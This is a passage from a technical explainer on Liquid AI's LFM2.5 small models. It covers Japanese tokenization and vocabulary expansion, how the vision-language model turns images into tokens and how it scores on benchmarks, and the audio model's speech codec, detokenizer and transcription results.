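| JFBench | 54.77 | – | 36.67 | 36.61 | 31.26 |
| GSM8K | 62.20 | 56.0 | 50.20 | 46.00 | 42.80 |
| MATH-500 | 62.80 | – | 50.00 | 56.40 | 25.40 |
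| HumanEval+ (programming) | 49.39 | – | 28.66 | 47.56 | 51.22 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 48.00 | – | 46.29 | 52.45 | 50.57 |

Instruction following again improved far more than knowledge, gaining 21 points over the January model while knowledge gained 3.5. Part of that improvement may be specific to M-IFEval, where the June model leads Instruct by 39 points. Its lead is only 18 points on JFBench, another test of following Japanese instructions.

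In Liquid AI's own table, Qwen3 and Granite both score higher than the Japanese model in tool use, and Granite scores slightly higher in programming. These results contradict the company's claim, repeated in PR Times' *Liquid AI Releases High-Performance Small Language and Audio Models for Japanese* (2026), of peak performance for the model's size in areas including coding and tool use. On the new culture test, the June model leads Granite by only 1.4 points, and Liquid AI advises against using it for knowledge-intensive tasks.

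There are no published English scores for either Japanese model, so it is unknown how much, if at all, specialising in Japanese weakened their English. This matters because Liquid AI recommends the June model for bilingual assistants.

Liquid AI is aiming the June models at carmakers, manufacturers, robotics, finance and public services, but it hasn't named a customer using either text model. Its best-known Japanese deployment is a vision-language model on a Sharp phone. The company says Sharp had already tried other open models, including Llama, and found that they were too slow and used too much memory. The model on the phone has about 2 billion parameters, so it isn't LFM2.5-VL-1.6B.

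### How Japanese becomes tokens

Language also affects speed, because the same message can take more tokens in one language than in another. LFM2.5-1.2B's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens comes from byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single bytes as tokens, adds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full, so common strings become single tokens while rare ones stay split into several.

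This puts Japanese at a disadvantage to English. A Japanese character normally takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter, so BPE needs two merges to build it. More than 2,000 kanji are in everyday use, and most need their own token before BPE can combine them into words. When most of the sample is English, English pairs are more frequent and take up more of the vocabulary.

Liquid AI's *Tokenizer Expansion* uses the example "The train is running ten minutes late." In Japanese, this could be 電車が10分遅れています。, which has 13 characters and 35 bytes. The number of tokens depends on how many merges the vocabulary contains:

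| Merges available | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Single bytes | 35 |
| Enough for each character | 電 · 車 · が · 1 · 0 · 分 · 遅 · れ · て · い · ま · す · 。 | 13 |
| Enough for common words and endings | 電車 · が · 10 · 分 · 遅れ · ています · 。 | 7 |

The word for "train", 電車, takes five merges: two for each character and one to join them.

Every extra token adds a decode step and takes up space in the context. If an answer took 100 tokens in English and 130 in Japanese, the Samsung phone would need 1.4 seconds to generate it in English and 1.9 in Japanese. At that ratio, a full context would hold about 23% less content in Japanese.

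LFM2.5's vocabulary nonetheless handles Japanese well for its size, because Liquid AI made Japanese a priority when designing it. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran et al., 2026) compares several tokenizers on the same Japanese text. Qwen3's needed 3% more tokens than Liquid AI's and GPT-4o's needed 18% more, although their vocabularies are two to three times as large. Gemma 3's needed 10% fewer, with four times the vocabulary. The texts differed between languages, so the counts don't show how Japanese compares with English.

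### Doubling the vocabulary

Thai, Hindi and Vietnamese were not priorities, and the original vocabulary splits their text into far more pieces. Liquid AI addressed this in LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a larger model released in May 2026, by expanding the vocabulary to 128,000 entries without restarting pretraining.

It kept the existing merges and continued BPE on text in many languages. Almost all the old tokens carried over, and each new one is an exact sequence of old ones. This gives every new token a sensible starting vector, the average of the vectors of its parts:

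```
new vector = (vector of part 1 + ... + vector of part N) / N
```

If a Thai word used to take two tokens with vectors (2, 0) and (4, 2), its new token starts at (3, 1). Liquid AI trained only the new vectors on 600 billion tokens, then the whole model on another 400 billion.

The average score on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9 when Liquid AI swapped the vocabulary. It recovered to 43.7 after the first stage of training and reached 48.3 after the second, though Smith and colleagues say the extra training may explain the final gain. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the Vietnamese score rose by 11.6 points and the Japanese score by 1.6.

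Two alternatives failed even though their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, held steady or rose slightly. When the researchers let the old vectors change during the first stage, the model began repeating itself, and its score for writing working programs fell to 1.8, compared with 43.9 for the method they chose. Using mostly English text in the second stage reduced the score on English competition mathematics to 27.0, compared with 61.8 for a balanced mix.

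The larger vocabulary saves tokens but makes each one slower to generate, because the processor has to read a bigger table at every step. Smith and colleagues estimated the net effect by multiplying the two:

```
change in speed per character = old token count / new token count
                                × new decode speed / old decode speed

Thai, on a Snapdragon phone chip:      4.00 × 48/53 = 3.62
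Japanese, on the same chip:            1.08 × 48/53 = 0.98
```

| Language | Old token count ÷ new | Estimated speed per character on the phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 4.00 | 3.62× |
| Bengali | 3.35 | 3.03× |
| Vietnamese | 2.59 | 2.35× |
| Hindi | 2.38 | 2.16× |
| Arabic | 1.40 | 1.27× |
| Korean | 1.19 | 1.08× |
| Chinese | 1.09 | 0.99× |
| Japanese | 1.08 | 0.98× |
| English | 1.01 | 0.91× |

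The researchers measured the token counts and decode speeds separately, so these are not timings of real Thai or Japanese answers. They stopped at 128,000 entries because 256,000 would have cut the phone chip's decode speed by 37%.

The June JP model came out about a week after LFM2.5-8B-A1B but kept the old vocabulary. Liquid AI doesn't say why, but the larger vocabulary would have had little benefit. It would have improved compression by 8%, but added about 128 million parameters to a model of 1.17 billion, increasing the data read for each token by 11%. The model would have generated Japanese answers about 3% more slowly, although it would have read long Japanese prompts slightly faster and fitted more text into its context.

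## How does the vision-language model read images?

LFM2.5-VL-1.6B turns an image into tokens and puts them in the prompt alongside the text. Its backbone, LFM2.5-1.2B-Base, then processes both in the same way. A small image takes up to 256 tokens and a large one about 2,800, so resolution affects how much detail the model can detect and how long the user waits.

### From pixels to tokens

Liquid AI specifies the image encoder, tile size and token limits for LFM2.5-VL-1.6B, but it describes the connector between encoder and backbone only for the predecessor, LFM2-VL, in the *LFM2 Technical Report*. The connector is probably the same, because Liquid AI calls the new model a refreshed version of the old one on a new backbone.

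| Step | Result for a 512 × 512 image | Documented for |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 1,024 patches | Neither (inferred from the token count) |
| Encode the patches with SigLIP2 | 1,024 vectors of 1,152 numbers | LFM2.5-VL |
| Join each block of 2 × 2 patches (PixelUnshuffle) | 256 vectors of 4,608 numbers | LFM2-VL only |
| Convert to the backbone's format with a small network | 256 vectors of 2,048 numbers | LFM2-VL only |

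SigLIP2 is a Google encoder trained to match images with their captions. Its parameters, about 400 million, and the backbone's 1.17 billion make up the 1.6 billion in the model's name. Liquid AI uses the NaFlex variant, which accepts images of different shapes, so a wide photo doesn't have to be squashed into a square.

PixelUnshuffle joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end, which turns four image tokens into one. This step loses no information, but the small network then compresses the 4,608 numbers into 2,048. Liquid AI says this saved a lot of memory and computation in LFM2-VL and lowered quality only slightly. Each final token covers an area of 32 × 32 pixels, enough for several letters of small print.

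The patch size follows from a figure published by the LiteRT community, a group on Hugging Face that converts models for Google's LiteRT-LM software. It reports 256 tokens for a 512 × 512 image:

```
512 / 16    = 32 patches per side
32 × 32     = 1,024 patches
1,024 / 4   = 256 tokens
```

### Large images

The model splits a large image into non-overlapping tiles of 512 × 512 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. In LFM2-VL, the software first resizes the image to the nearest supported shape, then cuts it into two to ten tiles. Special tokens mark each tile's position. A word that crosses the border between two tiles is split, and the thumbnail may be too coarse to make it readable.

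```
10 tiles × 256 tokens + 256 for the thumbnail = 2,816 tokens
```

This matches the technical report's maximum of about 2,800. Eleven such images would nearly fill the 32,768-token context.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari et al., 2026) reports image token counts for LFM2.5-VL-450M, a smaller model in the same series. The researchers work at Tether AI Research, which develops a rival model. A 2,048 × 1,024 image produced 2,290 tokens, which is consistent with eight tiles of 256 tokens each and a 242-token thumbnail. A 512 × 1,024 image produced only 242 tokens, although it has twice as many pixels as one tile. The software apparently shrank it instead of splitting it, discarding about half the pixels. If the 1.6B model follows the same rules, an image slightly too large for one tile can lose detail that a much larger one would keep.

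Very large images also lose detail. Ten tiles hold 2.6 million pixels, so a 12-megapixel phone photo loses more than three-quarters of its pixels. Cropping the photo first helps the model read fine print.

### How long the user waits

At the Samsung phone's prefill rate of 335 tokens per second, the image tokens alone would take:

```
One tile:                      256 / 335 = 0.8 seconds
Ten tiles and a thumbnail:   2,816 / 335 = 8.4 seconds
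```

That rate comes from a test with a 1,000-token text prompt. With 4,000 tokens, LFM2-1.2B, which has the same architecture, slowed to 222 tokens per second. At that speed, the large image would take 12.7 seconds. The actual time is probably between that and the time at the faster rate.

Both estimates leave out the encoder. It has fewer parameters than the backbone but processes four times as many inputs, 1,024 patches instead of 256 tokens. Multiplying parameters by inputs gives about 410 billion for the encoder and 300 billion for the backbone. If both computed at the same rate, the encoder would more than double the wait, to about 1.8 seconds for one tile and 20 seconds for the largest image.

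Some measurements of the 450M model include its encoder, which has only 86 million parameters. On a Galaxy S25 Ultra, Hashmi and colleagues measured 5.7 seconds to the first token with a 512 × 512 image and 43 seconds with a 2,048 × 1,024 one. Liquid AI reports 2.4 seconds for the smaller image on the same phone. The software may explain much of the difference, because Hashmi and colleagues used their own modified version of llama.cpp. On an iPhone 15, an older phone, they measured 0.4 seconds for the smaller image and 4.1 seconds for the larger one.

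Developers can reduce the wait by lowering the maximum number of tokens or tiles, without retraining the model. Liquid AI found that LFM2-VL's accuracy declined gradually as it lowered these limits. The effect seems to depend on the task. When Hashmi and colleagues cut the tokens in their own model without retraining it, its score on questions about charts fell from 78.7 to 69.4, while its score on scanned documents barely changed. A version trained with fewer tokens from the start scored 77.4 on the charts.

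### Training

Liquid AI trained LFM2-VL in three stages:

1. **Connector.** Liquid AI froze the encoder and backbone and trained only the connector, using images with captions.
2. **Mid-training.** It then trained all three parts together on about 50 billion tokens, with the encoder learning at a fifth of the rate of the other two. The data began as text only, and the share of text fell to 30% over the first 5% of the steps. Tiling was mostly off to save computation.
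3. **Fine-tuning.** Liquid AI switched tiling on and trained several versions on about 50 billion tokens of questions, conversations and instructions. Some 5% of the data had more than one image.

The first stage turned out to be unnecessary, since introducing images gradually in the second stage worked just as well without it. Liquid AI kept the first stage because it did no harm. The company also added blur, noise and distortion to some document images to prepare the model for poor scans. These details mainly describe the 3-billion-parameter LFM2-VL, but Liquid AI trained the smaller models in a similar way.

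The only specific change Liquid AI has disclosed for LFM2.5-VL-1.6B is the new backbone, pretrained on 28 trillion tokens. The company also says it tuned the model for "stronger real-world performance" but doesn't describe the data or methods. The gains over LFM2-VL could therefore come from the backbone, the image training or both.

### The January results

Liquid AI compared the model with its predecessor, with InternVL3.5-1B from Shanghai AI Laboratory and with Apple's FastVLM-1.5B:

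| Benchmark | What it asks | LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | LFM2-VL-1.6B | InternVL3.5-1B | FastVLM-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 | Read text in images, locate it and reason about it | 41.44 | 35.11 | 33.53 | 26.61 |
| InfoVQA | Answer questions about infographics | 62.71 | 58.35 | 60.99 | 23.92 |
| BLINK | Solve perception puzzles, such as which point is nearer, often across several images | 48.82 | 44.50 | 44.19 | 43.29 |
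| MM-IFEval | Obey several constraints when writing about an image | 52.29 | 46.35 | 36.17 | 24.99 |
| MMMB | Answer multiple-choice questions in seven languages | 76.96 | 72.13 | 68.93 | 64.84 |
| Multilingual MMBench | The same, with a different set of questions | 65.90 | 60.57 | 58.32 | 50.89 |
| RealWorldQA | Answer questions about everyday scenes, including views from cars | 64.84 | 65.75 | 57.12 | 61.56 |
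| MMStar | Answer questions that can't be solved without the image | 50.67 | 49.87 | 50.27 | 53.13 |
| MMMU | Solve college-level problems with diagrams and charts | 40.56 | 39.67 | 41.89 | 38.78 |

LFM2.5-VL-1.6B has the highest score on six of the nine tests, and it scored four to six points higher than its predecessor on each of the six. They include the tests of reading text and following instructions, which matter most for its suggested uses. The drop on RealWorldQA is seven of 765 questions and could easily be chance, as could the gains of less than a point on MMStar and MMMU.

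For the multilingual tests, Liquid AI had GPT-4.1-mini translate the English questions and averaged the scores. The scores show that the model understands questions in Arabic or Korean better than before, but they don't measure whether it can read a street sign in those languages.

The vision scores are more consistent than the company's text scores. Liquid AI ran all of them with VLMEvalKit, a public testing toolkit, and the older models' scores are identical to those in December's technical report on every benchmark the two share. However, January's table omits six of the twelve tests used in December, and InternVL3.5-1B had beaten LFM2-VL-1.6B on five of those six. One of the five was the original OCRBench, where InternVL led by 790 to 729 out of 1,000. January's table replaces it with OCRBench v2, on which LFM2-VL-1.6B is slightly ahead. Without new scores on the omitted tests, it is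 hard to say that LFM2.5-VL-1.6B is better than InternVL overall.

Strict scoring also affects some results. InfoVQA normally accepts an answer only if it closely matches the reference wording. When Hashmi and colleagues used a language model as a more flexible judge, LFM2.5-VL-450M gained 5.6 points on InfoVQA, while two wordier rivals gained about 11. A gap that size would be enough to reverse the 1.7-point lead over InternVL in January's table, but nobody has rescored those two models.

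### The cost in text ability

The vision model is much weaker than Instruct on text-only tasks. Liquid AI reports that it scores 71.89 on IFEval, against Instruct's 86.23, and 29.61 on MMLU-Pro, against 44.35. Its GPQA score of 25.45 is about what random guessing would achieve.

Part of the difference comes from the starting model. Liquid AI built the vision-language model from Base, so it didn't inherit the reinforcement learning that made Instruct good at following instructions. In the previous generation, LFM2-VL-1.6B also trailed its text-only counterpart on IFEval, by 11 points, but its published MMLU-Pro score was five points higher. Learning to process images evidently doesn't have to reduce a model's knowledge.

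The test setups may not match either. The note about VLMEvalKit covers only the vision scores, and Liquid AI doesn't say how it ran the text benchmarks for this model. Gaps of about 14 points are probably too large for differences in method alone to explain, but their exact size is uncertain. An app that needs strong text skills as well as vision may have to store both models.

### Outside tests and uses

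The LiteRT community tested the 1.6B model on five simple synthetic images. The original version got all five right. After conversion to run on phones, it still recognised a colour and read words correctly, but failed to identify a shape or count three squares. The converted encoder and connector gave the same output as the originals, so the group attributes the errors to the way the software runs the model. The converted version also accepts only one image per prompt and shrinks it to 512 × 512, so it loses the tiling that makes dense documents readable.

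Five images are too few to check Liquid AI's benchmark scores. The best outside check is by Hashmi and colleagues, who ran the 450M model on 17 benchmarks. Their scores are within a point of Liquid AI's on MMStar, RealWorldQA, POPE (which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image) and InfoVQA (with strict scoring). Their scores are two to five points lower on MMMU, MM-IFEval, MMBench and MMVet (which has open-ended answers).

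Part of that gap may come from the choice of judge, because MM-IFEval and MMVet use a language model to grade answers. The 450M model scored from 36.9 to 47.8 on MM-IFEval, depending on which of three models graded it. MM-IFEval scores from different publications are therefore comparable only if the publications used the same judge.

LFM2.5-VL-450M averaged 59.6 across the 17 benchmarks, ahead of nanoVLM-460M (54.9) and SmolVLM2-500M (52.5) but behind Tether's own model (62.3). On 395 prompts that called for long answers, LFM2.5-VL-450M fell into a doom loop twice, compared with once for Tether's model, four times for nanoVLM and six times for SmolVLM2. These counts are too small to rank the models.

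Published uses of the vision models are mostly demonstrations and support for particular chips. Liquid AI has an example program that uses LFM2.5-VL-1.6B to extract payment data from invoices without sending them anywhere. According to Liquid AI, the chipmaker Ambarella says developers can already run LFM2.5-VL models on its hardware. A version of the older *LFM2-VL-450M* for a Synaptics chip processes each image once and keeps the resulting KV cache, so users wait for image processing only on the first question about each image.

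### The later vision models

LFM2.5-VL-450M, released in April 2026, added the ability to locate objects, which LFM2-VL was not trained to do. Given a description of an object, it returns a bounding box, the coordinates of a rectangle around that object. It scored 81.28 on RefCOCO-M, which tests this skill. It can also call tools, but only in response to text. Its object-counting score rose from 47.6 to 73.3, while its InfoVQA and MMMU scores fell by one to two points. Liquid AI says it used preference training and reinforcement learning for this model, but has not said so for the 1.6B model.

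Two further models specialise in data extraction. A developer lists the fields to find, such as a date and a total, and the model returns them as JSON. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-450M-Extract* describes the smaller model, and its *LFM2.5-VL-1.6B-Extract-GGUF* offers a compressed version of the larger one.

In August 2026, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B* introduced a model with 3.1 billion parameters that can operate a screen. It averaged 80.7 on ScreenSpot-v2, which tests whether a model can find the button or field that matches an instruction. The earlier LFM2-VL-3B scored about 5. The new model also improved from 50.2 to 61.5 on BLINK and can call tools in response to images. Liquid AI quadrupled the number of tokens used for the image part of pretraining, then added distillation from a larger model, as well as Antidoom and reinforcement learning.

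Liquid AI reports that LFM2.5-VL-3B averages 69.4 across 28 vision benchmarks, up from 57.2 for LFM2-VL-3B and close to the 70.1 of Qwen3.5-4B, which is about 50% larger. About two-thirds of the improvement over LFM2-VL-3B comes from the three ScreenSpot tests. Every model answered without reasoning, which suits LFM2.5-VL-3B because it has no reasoning mode, but may understate what Qwen and Gemma can do with reasoning turned on.

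A month later, Liquid AI's *Accelerating vision-language models with LFM2.5-VL-DSpark* (2026) presented an add-on that makes the 3B model generate text faster. A draft model of about 280 million parameters proposes several tokens at a time, and the main model checks them in one pass. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developer forum, reports decoding speedups of up to 2.66 times on an Nvidia H100 and 3.13 times on an Apple M5 Max. The add-on doesn't speed up the encoder or prefill, so it helps little when a user asks for a short answer about a large image. LFM3 replaces SigLIP2 with an encoder that Liquid AI developed itself.

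## How does the audio model listen and speak?

LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B is a single model that takes in speech and generates a reply as spoken audio. It transcribes English about as accurately as Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech-recognition model of the same size. It is much weaker at answering spoken questions than a competing model with three times as many parameters.

### One model instead of three

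A conventional voice assistant is a chain of three models. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Developers can replace each model separately and read the text that passes between them. But the text doesn't record how the user spoke, so the language model can't tell a cheerful "fine" from an angry one. In the simplest version, each model also starts only after the previous one finishes.

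Liquid AI says a single model removes these "information barriers" and greatly reduces delay. LFM2.5-Audio's backbone receives the sound itself, as vectors, so it could respond to tone. *LFM2-Audio*, Liquid AI's launch post for the predecessor, lists emotion detection as a use, but no published score for either model measures it.

The single model still has specialised parts:

| Part | Parameters | Task |
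|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 115 million | Turns speech into vectors |
| Backbone | 1.17 billion | Reads speech and text, writes text, and produces one vector for each slice of speech |
| RQ-Transformer | 115 million | Turns each of those vectors into codes |
| Detokenizer | 35 million | Turns the codes into a waveform |

Most of the details below come from the *LFM2 Technical Report*, which describes LFM2-Audio. Liquid AI lists the same kinds of parts for LFM2.5-Audio, with a newer backbone, so the details probably apply to it too.

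### From sound to vectors

The model receives a waveform with 16,000 measurements per second. Every 10 milliseconds, the software takes a 25-millisecond window and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which separates low pitches more finely than high ones, as human hearing does. The software then takes logarithms to keep loud sounds from swamping quiet ones. The results are called log-mel features.

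A few convolution layers reduce the number of vectors by a factor of eight:

```
1 second / 0.01 seconds = 100 feature vectors
100 / 8                 = 12.5 vectors, one for every 0.08 seconds
```

The encoder then applies 17 layers of FastConformer, a speech network that combines convolutions with attention. The encoder comes from canary-180m-flash, an Nvidia speech-recognition model. A small connector network converts each vector from 512 numbers to the 2,048 that the backbone uses.

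At 12.5 vectors per second, the 32,768-token context could hold at most about 44 minutes of speech, and less if it also has to hold a transcript. An app would have to split a recording of an hour-long meeting.

### From codes to sound

The input vectors can take any values, which preserves detail that rounding would lose. For output, the model needs a fixed list of options to choose from, as it has with text, so it generates speech as codes from Mimi, an audio codec from the French laboratory Kyutai. Eight codes describe each 0.08-second frame, and each code selects one of 2,048 entries in its own codebook. One of the eight mainly captures what the voice is saying, and the other seven capture how it sounds.

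Mimi uses residual vector quantization, in which each code corrects the error left by earlier ones. Suppose the value to store is 7.3. If the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the nearest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the next contains −2, 0 and 2, adding 2 reduces the error to 0.3. Mimi does the same with vectors instead of single numbers.

For each frame, the backbone runs once and produces one vector. The RQ-Transformer uses that vector to write the eight codes one after another. The model then looks up a vector for each code, adds the eight together and feeds the sum back to the backbone to start the next frame. One second of speech requires:

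```
Frames:                 1 / 0.08 = 12.5
Backbone steps:         12.5 × 1 = 12.5
RQ-Transformer steps:   12.5 × 8 = 100
```

The RQ-Transformer is about a tenth of the backbone's size, so its 100 steps cost less than the backbone's 12.5. Multiplying steps by parameters shows the saving over having the backbone write every code:

```
Backbone and RQ-Transformer: 12.5 × 1.17 billion + 100 × 0.115 billion =  26 billion
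Backbone alone:              100 × 1.17 billion                        = 117 billion
```

The Samsung phone runs 70 backbone steps per second, so the backbone would take 1.4 seconds to write the codes for one second of speech by itself, and playback would keep stopping. The actual design takes about 0.32 seconds, if time is proportional to the parameters read.

The detokenizer turns each frame into a vector and repeats it six times, giving 75 vectors per second. These pass through a small LFM2 with five gated short convolutions and three sliding-window attention layers. For each vector, the network predicts the strength and phase of every frequency in a short stretch of sound. An inverse Fourier transform combines these into a waveform with 24,000 samples per second.

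### Interleaved and sequential generation

In conversation, the model alternates between six text tokens and 12 audio frames. The technical report compares the text to a chain of thought, because the model first generates its reply in text, on which it has had far more training, and then converts it to speech.

Here is how it would generate an answer of 15 text tokens that takes 4.4 seconds to say:

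| The model writes | Text so far | Speech so far |
|---|---|---|
| 6 text tokens | 6 tokens | None |
| 12 frames | 6 tokens | 0.96 seconds |
| 6 text tokens | 12 tokens | 0.96 seconds |
| 12 frames | 12 tokens | 1.92 seconds |
| 3 text tokens and an end-of-text marker | 15 tokens | 1.92 seconds |
| 31 frames and an end-of-audio marker | 15 tokens | 4.40 seconds |

Twelve frames last nearly a second, and a person usually says fewer than six tokens' worth of words in that time, so the text stays ahead of the speech. Because the pattern is fixed, the model doesn't need to write a control token at every switch.

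Speech can begin after six text tokens, however long the answer is. On the Samsung phone, prefilling a four-second question would take about 0.15 seconds, and generating the first six text tokens and the first audio frame would take another 0.1 seconds. The encoder and detokenizer would add to that. Writing a full 100-token answer before speaking would take 1.4 seconds. Liquid AI reports an average delay of under 100 milliseconds for LFM2-Audio with a four-second question, but it doesn't name the hardware, which was probably faster than a phone's CPU.

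Sequential generation produces one kind of output at a time, and the model switches by writing a special token. It starts with text by default, which suits transcription. To read text aloud, it writes the start-of-audio token first and stops when the speech ends. Liquid AI's *Liquid Audio*, the page for its Python package, gives the instruction that each task needs:

| Task | Mode | System prompt |
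|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | Interleaved | "Respond with interleaved text and audio." |
| Transcription | Sequential | "Perform ASR." |
| Reading aloud | Sequential | "Perform TTS. Use the UK male voice." |

ASR stands for automatic speech recognition and TTS for text-to-speech. The other ready-made voices are UK female, US male and US female. Developers can also fine-tune the model on recordings of another voice. In the package's examples, the app marks the start and end of each turn, so a live assistant also needs a way to detect when the user has finished speaking.

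Liquid AI's *Audio Models* advertises multilingual speech recognition and voice-controlled tool use, but the model's own page lists only English and gives no tool-use score.

### Training on synthetic conversations

Liquid AI trained LFM2-Audio in three phases. It first trained only the connector, using transcription data, then trained the whole model on about 100 billion tokens, 62% of them text, and finally post-trained it. One pass through the data included about 146,000 hours of speech as input and 326,000 hours as output.

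Much of this training data was synthetic. Liquid AI used other models to turn text conversations into spoken ones, adding pauses, filler words such as "uh" and responses such as "mm-hmm". It also used voice cloning to vary the users' accents, pitch and speaking style.

The loss gives the first of the eight codes in a frame, which carries the meaning, a weight of 100. The weights fall exponentially to 1 for the eighth, so the first code accounts for almost half of the total weight. Liquid AI found that this weighting made the speech sound better.

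It hasn't described the training of LFM2.5-Audio beyond the new backbone.

### Eight times faster at what?

The eightfold speedup in the January announcement is for the new detokenizer, compared with Mimi's own decoder at the same precision on a mobile CPU. Liquid AI doesn't say which CPU. The effect on the whole model depends on f, the share of the original time that the detokenizer took:

```
speedup of the whole model = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/8)
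```

| Detokenizer's share of the original time | Speedup of the whole model |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× |
| 50% | 1.8× |
| 90% | 4.7× |
| 100% | 8× |

If the detokenizer used to account for half of a one-second job, making it eight times faster would cut the total to 0.5 + 0.0625, or about 0.56 seconds. Even a detokenizer that took no time would only double the job's speed.

Liquid AI hasn't published the share, but half is a reasonable guess. litert-community's *Mimi (Kyutai 2024)*, a phone version of the codec, takes about 0.35 seconds to encode and decode one second of audio on a Pixel 8a. That is close to the estimated 0.32 seconds for writing the codes on the Samsung phone. The comparison is rough because the phones differ and the 0.35 seconds includes encoding. But the Pixel's graphics processor did the heaviest work, and a CPU alone would be slower.

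Even a modest overall speedup can matter, because a device has to generate speech at least as fast as it plays it. Liquid AI found Mimi's decoder too slow for its target hardware.

The December 2025 technical report describes the new detokenizer as part of LFM2-Audio, but the released LFM2-Audio used Mimi's decoder, as the example code in Liquid AI's *LFM2-Audio-1.5B* shows. The llama.cpp code change that added support for the new detokenizer, *model : add tokenizer from LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B*, describes it as introduced in LFM2.5-Audio. Liquid AI had evidently designed the detokenizer by December and first released it in January, along with the new backbone and a version trained to run at 4 bits.

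### Speech at 4 bits

Quantizing Mimi's decoder to 4 bits noticeably reduces its quality, while the new detokenizer comes close to the full-precision original:

| Detokenizer | STOI | UTMOS | DNSMOS (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimi, 32-bit | 0.89 | 3.65 | 3.12 and 3.68 |
| LFM2.5, 4-bit | 0.89 | 3.53 | 3.09 and 3.66 |
| Mimi, 4-bit | 0.87 | 3.11 | 2.98 and 3.62 |

Higher scores are better on every metric. STOI estimates how intelligible speech is by comparing it with a clean recording. UTMOS and DNSMOS are neural networks that predict how listeners would rate the speech. *Developing a Speech Language Model for Basque* (2026) notes that UTMOS was trained mainly on English and Japanese speech, so it suits English.

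Liquid AI attributes the result to quantization-aware training. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values. Ordinary quantization rounds the parameters after training, and the errors can add up. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart and two parameters of 0.34 should add up to 0.68. Rounding each gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding during training, so the network can learn to use 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.7. Training normally updates an unrounded copy of each parameter, because most updates are too small to move a rounded value to the next available value.

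The table doesn't show how much this training contributed. It has no 32-bit score for the new detokenizer, and Liquid AI doesn't say that it gave Mimi the same training. The scores also cover only the conversion from codes to sound. Liquid AI says LFM2.5-Audio has better voices than its predecessor, but its evidence is a set of recordings with no ratings.

A complete audio model takes more space than the text model. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-JP-GGUF* lists four 4-bit files for the later Japanese version, which has the same design. The backbone is 664 megabytes, the encoder is 210, and the two files that handle speech output are 150 together, for a total of about 1 gigabyte.

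### Does it answer spoken questions better?

VoiceBench has nine tests in which a model hears a request and answers in text. The table shows eight of them, and the average also includes the ninth, which tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. LFM2-Audio appears twice because Liquid AI published different scores for it in December and January.

| Test | LFM2.5-Audio | LFM2-Audio, January | LFM2-Audio, December | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B |
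|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open questions, out of 5) | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.78 | 3.72 |
| CommonEval (same) | 3.53 | 3.49 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| WildVoice (same) | 3.15 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.42 |
| SD-QA (facts) | 30.92 | 30.56 | 34.81 | 44.94 |
| MMSU (academic subjects) | 33.04 | 31.95 | 33.99 | 55.29 |
| OBQA (basic science) | 44.40 | 44.40 | 45.49 | 76.26 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 49.54 | 30.54 | 51.20 | 61.30 |
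| IFEval (instructions) | 28.48 | 31.23 | 30.13 | 32.90 |
| Average of all nine, recalculated | 54.9 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 63.6 |

In January's results, LFM2.5-Audio appears to improve on its predecessor, LFM2-Audio, by about two points on average. Nearly all of that gain comes from BBH, where LFM2-Audio's score of 30.54 is probably a mistake. The launch table for LFM2-Audio listed that BBH score and an implausible 98.85 for IFEval. In December's results, 98.85 was the refusal score and IFEval was 30.13, so the launch table apparently had scores under the wrong headings. January's table has the corrected IFEval score but the old BBH score. With December's BBH score of 51.2, LFM2-Audio's average rises to 54.9, level with LFM2.5-Audio's. The same mix-up inflated the average of 56.8 that Liquid AI announced for LFM2-Audio.

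Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has 5 billion parameters in total despite its name, is far ahead of LFM2.5-Audio on facts and science. LFM2.5-Audio matches it on two of the three tests with open questions, where GPT-4o graded the answers.

LFM2.5-Audio is also far worse at following spoken instructions than Instruct is at following written ones. It scores 28.48 on the spoken IFEval, while Instruct scores 86.23 on the written one, though the tests aren't identical. Like the vision-language model, LFM2.5-Audio comes from Base and never had Instruct's further training.

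Ultravox's results are an argument for using a chain of separate models. Ultravox adds speech input to Llama 3.2 1B but can't generate speech. It scored 43.51 on spoken IFEval in the December results and averages 58.1 across the nine tests, ahead of LFM2-Audio. The technical report says the two perform similarly, and the LFM2.5-Audio page leaves Ultravox out. A developer could pair a model like Ultravox with a separate synthesiser, but this would use more memory and possibly add delay.

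### Transcription

The standard measure of transcription is the word error rate (WER):

```
WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken
```

If someone says "turn the lights off" and the model writes "turn lights of", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the WER is 2/4 = 50%. Lower is better:

| Recordings | LFM2.5-Audio | LFM2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Whisper-large-v3 |
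|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 15.63 | 15.36 | 15.05 | 15.95 |
| Earnings22 (company earnings calls) | 14.56 | 19.75 | 14.81 | 11.29 |
| GigaSpeech (podcasts, videos, audiobooks) | 10.47 | 10.63 | 11.76 | 10.02 |
| LibriSpeech clean (audiobooks) | 1.95 | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.01 |
| LibriSpeech other (harder audiobooks) | 4.30 | 4.39 | 4.52 | 3.91 |
| SPGISpeech (company earnings calls) | 2.76 | 4.17 | 3.24 | 2.94 |
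| TED-LIUM (talks) | 3.47 | 3.56 | 5.08 | 3.86 |
| VoxPopuli (European Parliament) | 7.13 | 9.93 | 5.60 | 9.54 |
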